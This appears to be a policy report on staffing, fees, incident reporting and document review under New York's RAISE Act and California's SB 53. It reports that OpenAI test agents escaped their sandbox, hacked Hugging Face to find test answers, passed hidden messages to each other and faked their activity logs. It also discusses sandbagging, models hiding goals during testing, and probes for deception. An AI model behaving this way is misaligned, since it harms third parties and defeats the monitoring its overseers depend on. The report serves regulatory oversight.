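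The main objection is that none of this experience concerns AI safety. DFS has worked on AI, but as something that financial companies use. The three pieces of AI guidance that Asrow developed in 2024 covered insurance underwriting and pricing, customer service at virtual currency companies, and cybersecurity risks. Checking an insurer's pricing model for discrimination teaches an examiner something about statistical models, but that won't help much in judging whether a frontier model could guide someone through making a pathogen. The office also takes DFS far outside its usual field, because the department now oversees large AI developers in New York and "not just those in financial services", according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

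The homeland security division works more directly on the harms the act addresses, such as weapons and cyberattacks. But like DFS, it would have had to recruit people who can evaluate frontier models, and it has less experience regulating companies. DFS looks like the better choice for the duties the act assigns.

A harder problem for the case for DFS is that the act omits the department's best tool, the power to examine companies. Financial regulators learn most of what they know by sending examiners into a company to look at its records and question its staff. DWT and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describe no such power. The office receives what developers send and can require more by rule, but the department's skill at examination will be of limited use if its staff have no right to examine developers.

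To fill that gap, Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the act in the Senate, and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the RAISE Act 2.0 at the end of October 2026. The bill would require state-licensed independent examiners to evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) quotes Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, who wants experts to be able to challenge companies' claims "without companies being able to run circles around them".

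### How the fees would work

Each large frontier developer must pay a pro rata share of the office's operating expenses. DWT's account gives no formula for the shares, and the choice of formula greatly affects how much each developer pays.

Suppose the office costs $5 million a year, enough for 20 people at $250,000 each including overheads, and the register lists five developers with annual revenues of $40 billion, $30 billion, $20 billion, $9 billion and $1 billion. All these figures are assumptions. The table shows what each developer would owe if the office split its costs equally or in proportion to revenue, and how those amounts would change if Developer A, the largest, left the register and the office's costs stayed the same.

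| Developer (assumed revenue) | Equal shares | Equal shares after A leaves | Shares by revenue | Shares by revenue after A leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ($40 billion) | $1,000,000 | – | $2,000,000 | – |
| B ($30 billion) | $1,000,000 | $1,250,000 | $1,500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| C ($20 billion) | $1,000,000 | $1,250,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,667,000 |
| D ($9 billion) | $1,000,000 | $1,250,000 | $450,000 | $750,000 |
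| E ($1 billion) | $1,000,000 | $1,250,000 | $50,000 | $83,000 |

The companies could easily afford any of these sums. Even a developer with just over $500 million in revenue would pay only about 0.2 percent of it if the cost were split equally. The assumed $5 million is about eight times what California gives Cal OES for SB 53. Fees of this size can pay for a much better-staffed office than a legislature is likely to fund from taxes.

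A revenue formula would also have to specify whose revenue counts. If it included affiliates' revenue, as the $500 million threshold does, a conglomerate that earns most of its money from advertising or retail could pay most of the total fees, while a company that only trains frontier models paid little.

Suppose Developer C thinks its $1 million bill is wrong and refuses to pay. The office would have $4 million to cover $5 million in costs. The act allows the office to recover the unpaid fee, and C could challenge the bill in state court through an Article 78 proceeding, the usual way to contest a New York agency's decision. C would normally have four months to start one. DWT's account doesn't mention a separate appeal for fees or whether the other four developers would have to make up the shortfall in the meantime. The office could settle both points by rule, ideally before it sends the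 first bill.

A developer might also try to avoid the fee by never registering. The daily fine adds up to $365,000 a year, well below C's $1 million share, so if that were the only penalty, not registering would be cheaper. But the developer might still have to pay the fee, and the attorney general could seek a much larger penalty by suing it for failing to file a required document.

To leave the register lawfully, a company would have to fall below the revenue threshold, merge with another developer, or stop developing, deploying and operating frontier models in New York. Moving its headquarters would not be enough, because the act covers models that people use in the state. Few companies would give up New York customers to avoid a fee of this size. A merger is more plausible. In the example, a merger would raise every other company's bill by a quarter under equal shares, even though the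 office had no more work to do.

Because so few companies pay the fees that fund the office, each has some interest in keeping it small. The main protection is that they can't withhold the fee as a bargaining tactic. They can still lobby over the office's budget, and therefore its size, because New York agencies need an appropriation from the Legislature before they can spend money, including money from fees.

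The fees also depend on the act surviving in court. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and DWT thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets. If a court blocked the act, the office could lose its income while it still had salaries to pay.

### Readiness in December 2026

On 21 September, just over three months before the RAISE Act took effect, Hochul announced Marc Gilman as the office's deputy director and first full-time employee (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman, who is in charge of implementing the act, is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham Law School. He was formerly head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. Spangler does not name a director or say how many more people the office plans to hire.

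A compliance lawyer is a sensible person to start with, because the office's early work is legal and administrative. The office has to run the register, issue guidance, draft rules and work out the fees. Someone else will have to judge whether a developer's risk assessment is sound.

The size of the budget is less clear. Asrow told legislators in February that Hochul's proposed budget for 2026-27 would establish the office, but she didn't give a sum or a number of posts in her remarks about it. DWT's description of the fees doesn't put a figure on the expenses they will cover. The first bills to developers will have to include that figure, because each developer pays a share of the total.

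The register is further along. The office opened its online portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers have until 1 January to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The report, dated 18 November, gives no count of registrations. Companies rarely file this kind of form long before the deadline, so a low count in December would mean little, and the list published in January will be a better test.

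DFS has so far been filling in details through guidance. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a compliance guide, says DFS has set the filing date for internal-use risk summaries at 30 days after each calendar quarter ends, but it cites no proposed or final regulation. If the first quarter to count is January to March 2027, the first summaries are due by 30 April. The office would then have four more months to find someone qualified to review them, although incident reports could arrive as soon as the law takes effect.

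Guidance is quicker to issue and easier to correct than a rule, so it suits dates and forms. The office will need a rule for anything a company might resist, such as a demand for more detail about an incident, because guidance cannot create a new legal duty.

The attorney general is also still hiring. Letitia James announced a new AI safety enforcement unit on 17 November and chose Cristy Phillips, formerly a special counsel in her office, to lead it. The oversight office and the enforcement unit it will rely on are therefore both likely to start 2027 with vacancies.

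The RAISE Act 2.0 would give the office more duties before it has settled into its present ones. Developers would have to file quarterly reports on how much of their AI research they have automated, and the office could limit the computing power they use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The bill would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years, including some that have not yet released a product. To set a limit, officials would have to know roughly how much computing power a developer needs for ordinary work and at what point more of it becomes dangerous. Experts disagree about that, and a wrong answer could cost a company billions of dollars or leave the public exposed to catastrophic risk.

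## Receiving and sorting incident reports

States should learn through incident reports when a frontier model has caused serious harm. Of the three reporting channels, only California's is operating during 2026, so only its record can be judged. In that channel's first year, AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's servers, and according to the state, OpenAI did not have to report the break-in.

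### Filing a report

In California, developers and members of the public file incident reports through the same secure portal, linked from the Cal OES website. SB 53 requires the form to ask for four items, but its wording, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, doesn't stop Cal OES from adding questions, such as whether the incident is still going on. It is less clear that developers would have to answer the added questions.

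A developer that learns more after filing may send an amended report but doesn't have to. First accounts of complicated incidents are often incomplete, and the first report could be the only one Cal OES gets.

The 24-hour warning of an imminent danger may not reach Cal OES, because the developer chooses which authority to tell. If the developer calls the local police, SB 53 doesn't require the police to pass the warning on, and Cal OES might not learn of the danger until the ordinary report arrives up to two weeks later. Cal OES could reduce this risk by giving developers a phone number that someone answers at all hours and asking them to call it as well as the police.

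For ordinary reports, New York's 72-hour period starts once the developer reasonably believes that an incident occurred, while California's 15-day period starts from "discovering" it. California's statute leaves open whether a company discovers an incident when it sees the event or when its lawyers conclude that the event qualifies. A company that took a month to reach that conclusion could argue that it was still on time, though New York's wording makes that argument much harder.

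Developers could also bypass the portal if Cal OES used its power to let them follow a federal reporting rule instead of California's. The federal rule would have to be at least roughly as strict, but it would not have to require reports to California. This would spare companies duplicate paperwork, but Cal OES would depend on a federal agency to pass reports on. The option has little use for now because the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law.

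### What Cal OES can do with a report

Reports go to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), part of Cal OES's Homeland Security Division. The division's deputy director, Jonathan Snow, testified about SB 53 at a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). The hearing's background paper, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes Cal-CSIC as the state's central hub for sharing threat intelligence and coordinating the response to cyberattacks. That makes it a sensible place to send a report about an AI system breaking into computers, but a less obvious one for a report about a model that helped someone make a pathogen.

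Cal-CSIC also has much other work. Snow described its efforts, after attacks on water systems elsewhere, to reach small water utilities in a state with more than 1,300 water districts. The weekend before the hearing, a cyberattack had forced a California city to shut down its technology, including its 911 system. In a bad week, emergencies like these could easily take up the time of the two people the budget provides for SB 53.

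Before Cal OES passes an incident report to other state or federal officials, it must strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The attorney general is probably the most useful recipient, because he can investigate. The law's list of recipients leaves out cities, water districts and private companies, even if one of them is the victim of the incident. Cal OES could presumably warn them about a threat in general terms without sending the report.

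The incident section of SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to demand more facts, inspect a developer's systems, or order a developer to fix a flaw or shut down a model. According to a 2025 bill analysis for the California Assembly, the reports are meant to ensure that severe events are "tracked and addressed in a timely manner". Cal OES can track events itself, but it needs the developer's cooperation or another agency's powers to get them addressed. Developers under public scrutiny will often cooperate, though one with something to hide has good reason to refuse.

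New York's office will start in a slightly better position than Cal OES because it can make rules that require more information. Each large developer must also register a main contact to take the office's questions, according to a summary of the act by IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. SB 53 gives Cal OES no such contact. But IRMI describes no power to inspect a developer or order it to stop using a model, so New York's officials will also depend heavily on developers' cooperation.

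### The four kinds of critical safety incident

New York's act, as IRMI sets it out, uses the same four categories as California's. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
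- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour

Every category except deception requires actual harm, so only deception can cover a near miss. If a foreign government stole the weights of the most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. The deception category also takes the most judgement, because somebody has to decide what a model's behaviour shows about the risk of a catastrophe.

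New York's differences are therefore in procedure, and an incident that falls outside California's definition will fall outside New York's too.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. To measure this accurately, it switched off the safety filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks. It confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages.

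KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models then exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine in OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. The California Assembly's background paper, quoting Politico, reports 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had been responsible.

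The category for model weights doesn't fit these events. It concerns the weights of a frontier model, which the agents were not trying to obtain, and it requires an injury.

The category for catastrophic harm is a slightly closer match, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the kinds of conduct it lists. But nothing suggests that the attack killed or seriously injured anyone, or caused close to $1 billion in damage.

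The legal category of loss of control requires death or bodily injury, although most people would probably apply the term to the intrusion because the agents left their sandbox and attacked a company that OpenAI had not told them to attack. John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told the August hearing that loss of control has both technical and legal meanings. He would not classify the incident legally until the company had finished its investigation. The hearing took place 20 days after OpenAI's announcement. If the incident had qualified, the 15-day deadline would have fallen no later than 5 August, and New York's 72-hour deadline around 24 July.

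The deception category is much harder to rule out. In late August, the AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that around 1,200 agents had found a message board where they left each other secret messages, and that 700 had joined the attack. According to Pho's (2026) Mission Local article, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs.

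Faking activity logs looks very much like a deceptive technique for subverting a developer's monitoring. But the behaviour must also take place outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads this exclusion as covering OpenAI's test. A narrower reading, that the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, seems closer to the text. On that reading, the exclusion would not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking.

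The behaviour also has to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and reasonable officials could disagree about whether it does. The agents attacked a company for days without human direction and hid some of what they did from the people meant to be watching them, which is a good reason to think the risk is higher than it had seemed. But they were trying to get the answers to a test, which is far less serious than causing a billion dollars in damage, and Lindsay stressed that the conditions were not representative of how OpenAI normally deploys its models.

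California's officials have not publicly explained how they applied the deception category. Snow told the hearing that the incident did not meet the threshold, and the discussion that followed was about injuries and billion-dollar losses. The Assembly's background paper describes the reporting duty as covering death, bodily injury and more than $1 billion in damage, and does not mention deception. METR and Redwood had not yet published their report when Snow testified, so he may not have known about the faked logs.

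Cal OES told Mission Local in September that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain why the Hugging Face incident fell outside the law. Cal OES should explain its reasoning on deception, because developers will probably treat the case as a guide to what they can leave unreported.

### How the definition limits what Cal OES hears

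Cal OES's point about the threshold is reasonable. AI companies face phishing emails and stolen passwords like any other business, so a duty to report every cybersecurity incident would overwhelm a small team with routine reports.

But a bigger team would not have learned any more about Hugging Face. Even with fifty AI specialists on 21 July, Cal OES would have had no right to a report from OpenAI and would have had to rely on the company's public announcement. New York's shorter deadline would not have helped either, because it applies only after a critical safety incident, and on the state's reading there had not been one.

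Several other incidents went unreported for the same reason. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had reached the internet through a misconfigured test and gained access to real organisations' systems. Meta also disclosed unauthorised access by its models. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents had hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover any of these incidents. KQED points out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington can tell how often such incidents have happened at companies that chose not to disclose them.

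A second gap is that SB 53 encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving models that aren't frontier models, but doesn't require it. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threat policy at Anthropic, told the hearing that one of the models in the Anthropic cases was not a frontier model. SB 53 therefore wouldn't have required Anthropic to report that model's part in the incident, even if someone had been hurt.

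Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said the law leaves "gaping holes" in what the state can learn about a serious cyberattack. CalMatters reported that Newsom has since asked for a broader definition that includes loss-of-control incidents. OpenAI itself wants the state to expand SB 53's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

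### What Cal OES has received

At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any reports had come in through the portal. He replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents and sharing information, and that OpenAI's incident had not met the threshold. He didn't give a number, perhaps because he was reluctant to discuss confidential reports in public, and Cal OES does not appear to have published one since. The number may well be zero. A bare count would be unlikely to reveal a trade secret, so Cal OES could release one without waiting for the yearly report it must send the Legislature from January 2027.

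Most of what the state is known to have learned came from companies' public statements. Snow acknowledged that the incidents had come to light through "voluntary public disclosure" rather than a legal duty. According to KQED, OpenAI said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but it didn't name them. Lindsay said the company was also sharing lessons about safe testing with government AI institutes in the United States and Britain. It isn't clear how much more Cal OES received than the public did.

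After the incidents, Cal-CSIC briefed frontier developers on their reporting duties under SB 53 and scheduled further meetings. By then the law had been in force for about seven months.

Bauer-Kahan suggested that the voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything SB 53 would produce. She is surely right about the level of detail, since the findings of a long technical investigation would not fit in a short and plain statement. But OpenAI decided what the outside investigators could look at. According to Mission Local, it limited METR and Redwood to an 18-day period beginning on 26 June, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. METR and Redwood also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. A state investigator would want to know what OpenAI knew in May and how it responded.

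The risk of public disclosure may also discourage companies from reporting near misses through the portal. SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public records law, but that exemption might not cover a voluntary report about something less serious. A journalist could then obtain the report unless another exemption applied. If the state wants to hear about near misses before the law requires companies to report them, it should give those reports the same protection.

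### Sorting the reports

Snow told the hearing that Cal-CSIC was still establishing its standard procedures for responding to serious AI incidents and deciding which agencies to involve. In the Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues list how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They also say California will need to make sure companies report enough information about serious incidents. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since moved to Cal OES, so the office has at least one person who has thought about the problem in detail.

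Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for future policy, which affects how reports should be sorted. An emergency agency will naturally put incidents that are still causing harm first, and it should. But if evidence is the aim, a contained incident that reveals a new kind of behaviour also deserves careful review soon afterwards. If Cal-CSIC closed such cases as soon as the danger had passed, the state would lose much of the evidence the law could provide.

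To decide what to escalate, officials need facts that the form doesn't require. Suppose OpenAI had reported that agents in an internal test had gained access to another company's servers and that it had stopped the test. That would be an adequate short and plain statement, but officials wouldn't know whether the agents still had stolen credentials or had entered other services, or whether OpenAI could trust its own logs. In the real case, the agents had reached accounts on several other online services and had faked some of the logs.

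Someone at Cal-CSIC should call the developer on the day a report arrives. If a model may still be running outside the developer's control, or if a victim may not know about the attack, the case should go straight to senior officials and the FBI. A case that involves a flaw in software other AI companies use should also go straight to them, because those companies' models could exploit it next.

It would be a mistake for Cal OES to ignore every public tip, even though the law only requires it to review developers' reports. Hugging Face knew about the attack days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were behind it. If Hugging Face had reported the attack through the portal, Cal OES might have treated the report as a public tip, because the reporting duty falls on the model's developer, not the victim.

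A web form that anyone can fill in will probably attract many complaints about rude or mistaken chatbots. Officials can sort tips quickly by looking for details that someone else could check, such as server logs, a model's name, or a phone number for an affected organisation. They should call back any organisation that reports an attack on its own systems, as well as people who independently describe the same event. But Cal OES should not reject a tip just because the sender hasn't shown that the event meets the legal definition, since hardly anyone outside a developer can tell how much computing power was used to train a model or whether the model used deception to evade the developer's monitoring.

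Confidentiality slows all of this. A report may describe an unfixed flaw, so the portal's contents would be valuable to an attacker. The need-to-know rule for risk summaries may also apply to incident reports, because it covers "any reports related to internal use of frontier models". A report on an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face might then reach only a few people, even though Cal OES would badly need advice. Cal OES can prepare by deciding in advance who needs to know. It can also restrict access to the full report and give other agencies a shorter version without the sensitive technical details.

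Cybersecurity staff can handle much of such a case without help, including finding out which servers an intruder reached and whether stolen passwords still work. They need an AI specialist for questions about the model itself, such as whether it deceived its developer or would behave the same way with its safety filters on. OpenAI divided its own investigation this way, bringing in the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike for the incident response and METR and Redwood to examine the agents' behaviour. Lindsay said there were billions of agent actions to go through.

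No state office could review that much material by itself. But a specialist could tell Cal-CSIC what to ask the company and whether the company's answers made sense. The specialist would have to be available within hours, so Cal OES should settle the contract and confidentiality terms before an incident. Cal OES would need a biologist on the same terms for a report about a biological weapon.

### How failure would show

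If the portal is empty, Cal OES can't tell from that alone whether no qualifying incident has happened, or whether developers have missed one or decided not to report it.

Cal OES can compare the reports filed through its portal with incidents that become public in other ways. Developers describe surprising behaviour in their system cards and blog posts, victims announce attacks, and journalists find incidents that companies have not disclosed. If one of these incidents looks reportable but isn't in the portal, Cal OES could ask the developer to explain in writing why it didn't file. The developer could refuse, but Cal OES would then have a reason to refer the matter to the attorney general.

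Comparing California's reports with New York's will provide a better check from January 2027. The two states define incidents the same way, and the largest developers will probably fall under both laws, so both states should receive nearly the same reports. New York should usually get them first. If New York receives a report and California still doesn't have it two weeks later, either the developer has missed California's deadline or the two states interpret the definition differently. The two offices would have to compare their records privately, because New York's first yearly report isn't due until January 2028.

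Outsiders would find it harder to detect a report that arrived on time and then sat unread. The developer might notice that nobody had called but would have little reason to complain. Legislators could find out by asking Cal OES for the date each report arrived and the date someone who understood it first read it.

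## Reviewing safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk summaries

Unlike incident reports, the other documents that developers write under these laws are about harm that might happen, so readers have to judge a company's predictions as well as its facts. Of these documents, Cal OES receives only the internal-use risk summaries. It can choose whether to read the frameworks and transparency reports, which developers publish.

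A review can be anything from ticking off headings to rerunning a company's tests, and generalists can do much of the simpler work.

### What a review involves

The simplest check is whether a document contains everything the law requires. The reviewer compares a framework against SB 53's ten required subjects, and a transparency report against a shorter list of required contents. A lawyer or a careful generalist can do this, but they should work from the statute rather than a summary. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* lists independent assessments among the things a framework must include. The statute only requires a developer to describe how it approaches using third parties for assessments, so a reviewer who relied on the Brookings list might fail a framework that complies.

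xAI's Grok 4 model illustrates what each check can find. xAI released it in July 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so the conduct described here did not break that law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that xAI released the model without a model card (also called a system card), although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. A reviewer would not need technical training to notice that the document was missing.

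The reviewer also has to check whether the company's thresholds and safeguards are specific enough to test. Suppose a developer promises not to release a model that completes more than half the tasks in a named hacking test until outside testers have tried and failed to get past the model's safeguards. Two people who disagree about the company could still agree on whether it kept that promise, but not if it had written that it "may consider" a delay when risks are severe. A lawyer can catch wording like that, but only a specialist can judge whether half the tasks is a sensible threshold or whether a model that completes a third of them is already dangerous.

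xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. A lawyer with both versions could spot the deletion. A specialist would have to judge whether the draft thresholds had been any good, and so how much the deletion mattered.

Next, the reviewer compares the model's report with the framework to check whether the company ran the tests it promised, whether the model crossed a threshold and, if so, whether the company applied the safeguards it had described. A generalist can do most of this. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4's results on cyber evaluations exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft framework, but a reviewer who had only the final version would have found no threshold to compare them with. The reviewer therefore needs the version that applied on the day of release.

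The hardest part of a review is checking whether the evidence supports the developer's claims. Suppose xAI had claimed, in a report published with Grok 4, that the model scored below the cyber threshold. A specialist reviewer would want to know how many attempts the model had at each task, whether it had the tools a real attacker would use, whether its safety filters were on, and how well skilled people do on the same test. A low score from a single attempt without tools would be weak evidence of safety. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish these details, so the reviewer would often have to rely on the developer to supply them voluntarily.

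### Studies that grade the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. They adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them among four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, giving firm commitments higher scores than discretionary ones.

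Anthropic scored highest overall at 34 percent, OpenAI scored 33 percent, and Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. xAI scored 16 percent overall but only 5 percent for treating risks. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54 percent, so the companies could improve a good deal by copying each other.

These scores don't show whether a framework complies with SB 53. Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard, and a framework could cover all ten of the law's subjects and still score badly. The scores also describe older documents. Anthropic, for example, issued a new version of its policy in February 2026. The study discloses that SaferAI, the research group behind it, had helped G42 write the framework that came third.

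More important for the state, the study found that many of the commitments were so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. If so, a more diligent reviewer at Cal OES would not help much, because the reviewer would have little to check the company's conduct against.

The study gives some idea of the effort a review takes, though it doesn't report the hours spent. One researcher scored three of the areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. They read over 100 pages of frameworks and wrote over 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions. They give no statistical measure of agreement, saying only that they kept revising until disagreements were minimal. That is a sensible way to reach a score, but it doesn't show how close a separate team's scores would have been.

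Scores can differ widely between graders. AI Lab Watch, which also scores AI companies, gave Meta 5 percent, while Stelling and colleagues gave it 21 percent. Both gave Google DeepMind 20 percent. Stelling and colleagues attribute the differences to their focus on written commitments, since other graders also count things like model cards and safety research. A state that published grades would have to state which of these it was measuring.

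*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Alaga and colleagues, is a simpler tool that a state could adopt. It grades a framework from A to F on each of seven criteria, using 21 indicators. They think governments, with help from academics and civil society, should decide whether a framework is adequate, because companies should not "grade their own homework".

They also suggest multiplying a company's scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance instead of averaging them. If a company scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.63 but the product is only 0.08, so a company can't make up for ignoring its framework by writing it well. Their formula attaches a weight to each score, but the weights wouldn't change any company's rank, because each would multiply every company's result by the same amount. To make effectiveness count for more, a state would have to raise that score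 to a power.

### Changes that developers don't announce

A developer that materially changes its framework must publish a justification, but the justification doesn't have to list the changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how much readers miss as a result. Zhu collected 43 framework versions from the same twelve developers, traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions, and compared each material change with the developer's account of the revision.

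In 64 percent of cases, the developer's account omitted which commitment had changed, in which direction, or both. Excluding vague announcements, such as a statement that the company had updated its security commitments, lowers the figure to 30 percent. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. By the broader measure, developers failed to disclose 70 percent of these changes, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened a commitment.

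An AI model coded the entries first, and Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 individually and sampled the rest. He reran the model three times and compared the runs using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The runs scored 0.92 to 0.94 on whether a change was material and, in the cases that called for judgement, 0.76 to 0.80 on whether the developer had announced it. No second person coded the changes independently, so these scores measure the model's consistency rather than its accuracy.

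The finding is still useful to a reviewer because it means the justification is a poor guide to what changed. The reviewer has to compare the new text with the old one, which developers sometimes remove. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file without changing its version number or address. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which closely follows SB 53's wording on revisions, went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and Anthropic has withdrawn the first three.

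Cal OES could solve this problem almost for free by having software save a dated copy of every framework each week. The attorney general could also use those copies if he had to prove what a company had promised.

### What tests of behaviour can establish

Most of the evidence in a transparency report comes from behavioural tests, in which evaluators give the model tasks and record what it does. If the model succeeds, the test shows that it has the ability. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, the evaluators may not have tried hard enough to draw it out, or the model may have held back on purpose (sandbagging).

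In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that no amount of behavioural testing can show that a model has no hidden goal, because a model that hides a goal during testing produces the same record as one that never had it. They accept that behavioural tests work well for narrower questions, such as whether a model is biased or has a particular ability.

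There is some evidence that this happens in practice. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, states that standard tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, and can change their behaviour accordingly.

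Researchers can learn more by examining a model's internal activity while it produces an answer, for example with a simple classifier called a linear probe. In one set of experiments that Seth and Sankarapu describe, probes detected 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones.

Even with that result, most of a probe's flags would be wrong if deception were rare. If one answer in a thousand were deceptive, a probe run on 100,000 answers would catch nearly all of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 1,000 honest ones. Only about one flag in eleven would be right, and people would still have to review the flagged answers. The tester also needs access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators rarely get and SB 53 doesn't give to Cal OES.

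Seth and Sankarapu rate seven laws, guidelines and international agreements on whether independent verifiers can currently get the access they need to check the claims involved. Only SB 53 gets their worst rating. This seems a little harsh, because they list the same kinds of access for the EU's AI Act but rate it less severely, and because SB 53 requires companies to provide their own assessments, not proof that a model has no hidden goals. But their warning about how much to trust those assessments is sound.

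Test results are good evidence that a model can do something dangerous. How well they support a claim that the model can't do it depends on how hard the evaluators tried to make it do so, which the reviewer can ask about. If a company cites only behavioural tests to support a claim that its model has no hidden goals, the reviewer should record the claim as unverified, however many tests the company ran.

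### How many hours the work would take

There is no official count of the large frontier developers that SB 53 covers, or of the models they released in 2026, because no agency receives the transparency reports. The calculation below therefore assumes five large developers, each of which has one framework that it revises twice a year, publishes six transparency reports a year, and produces a risk summary every three months.

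It also distinguishes two levels of review. In a basic check, a generalist looks for missing parts and vague wording and compares the documents with each other. In a technical review, a specialist also judges the thresholds and evidence and questions the developer.

The counts in these studies can help estimate review hours. Assessing one framework against Stelling and colleagues' 65 criteria would take about 16 hours at 15 minutes per criterion, or about 80 hours at an hour per criterion plus time for a second reader. Zhu traced an average of 59 commitments per revision, which would take about 8 hours at 8 minutes each, or 24 hours at 24 minutes each.

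The table allows three weeks, or 120 hours, for a technical review of a transparency report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that David Rein of METR spent that long trying to break part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Rein tested the systems themselves rather than reviewing a report, but his work gives a rough idea of how long an expert needs to learn something the company didn't already know. The other hours in the table are guesses.

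| Document | How Cal OES gets it | Number a year | Basic check: hours each | Basic check: total | Technical review: hours each | Technical review: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-use risk summary | Developer must send it | 20 | 8 | 160 | 40 | 800 |
| Frontier AI framework | Developer's website | 5 | 16 | 80 | 80 | 400 |
| Framework revision | Developer's website | 10 | 8 | 80 | 24 | 240 |
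| Transparency report | Developer's website | 30 | 12 | 360 | 120 | 3,600 |
| All documents | | 65 | | 680 | | 5,040 |

A full-time employee works roughly 1,800 hours a year after holidays, leave and training, so Cal OES's two positions provide 3,600 hours. If incident reports, the portal, the yearly report and other duties take half of those hours, 1,800 remain for reviewing documents. That is more than enough for a basic check of all 65 documents. A technical review of all of them would take nearly three times the available hours, mostly because of the transparency reports.

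The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Basic check of everything | Technical review of everything | Technical review of summaries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 680 hours | 5,040 hours | 800 hours |
| Twelve developers instead of five | 1,632 | 12,096 | 1,920 |
| Twelve transparency reports per developer instead of six | 1,040 | 8,640 | 800 |
| 40 hours for a technical review of a transparency report instead of 120 | 680 | 2,640 | 800 |
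| 120 hours for a technical review of a summary instead of 40 | 680 | 6,640 | 2,400 |
| One summary a year per developer instead of four | 560 | 4,440 | 200 |

Twelve developers is probably an overestimate, because some companies that have published frameworks may not meet the law's thresholds for computing power and revenue. California lets developers choose another reasonable schedule, so the one in the last row is possible. Fewer summaries would mean less work for Cal OES, but it could learn about a change in risk up to a year late.

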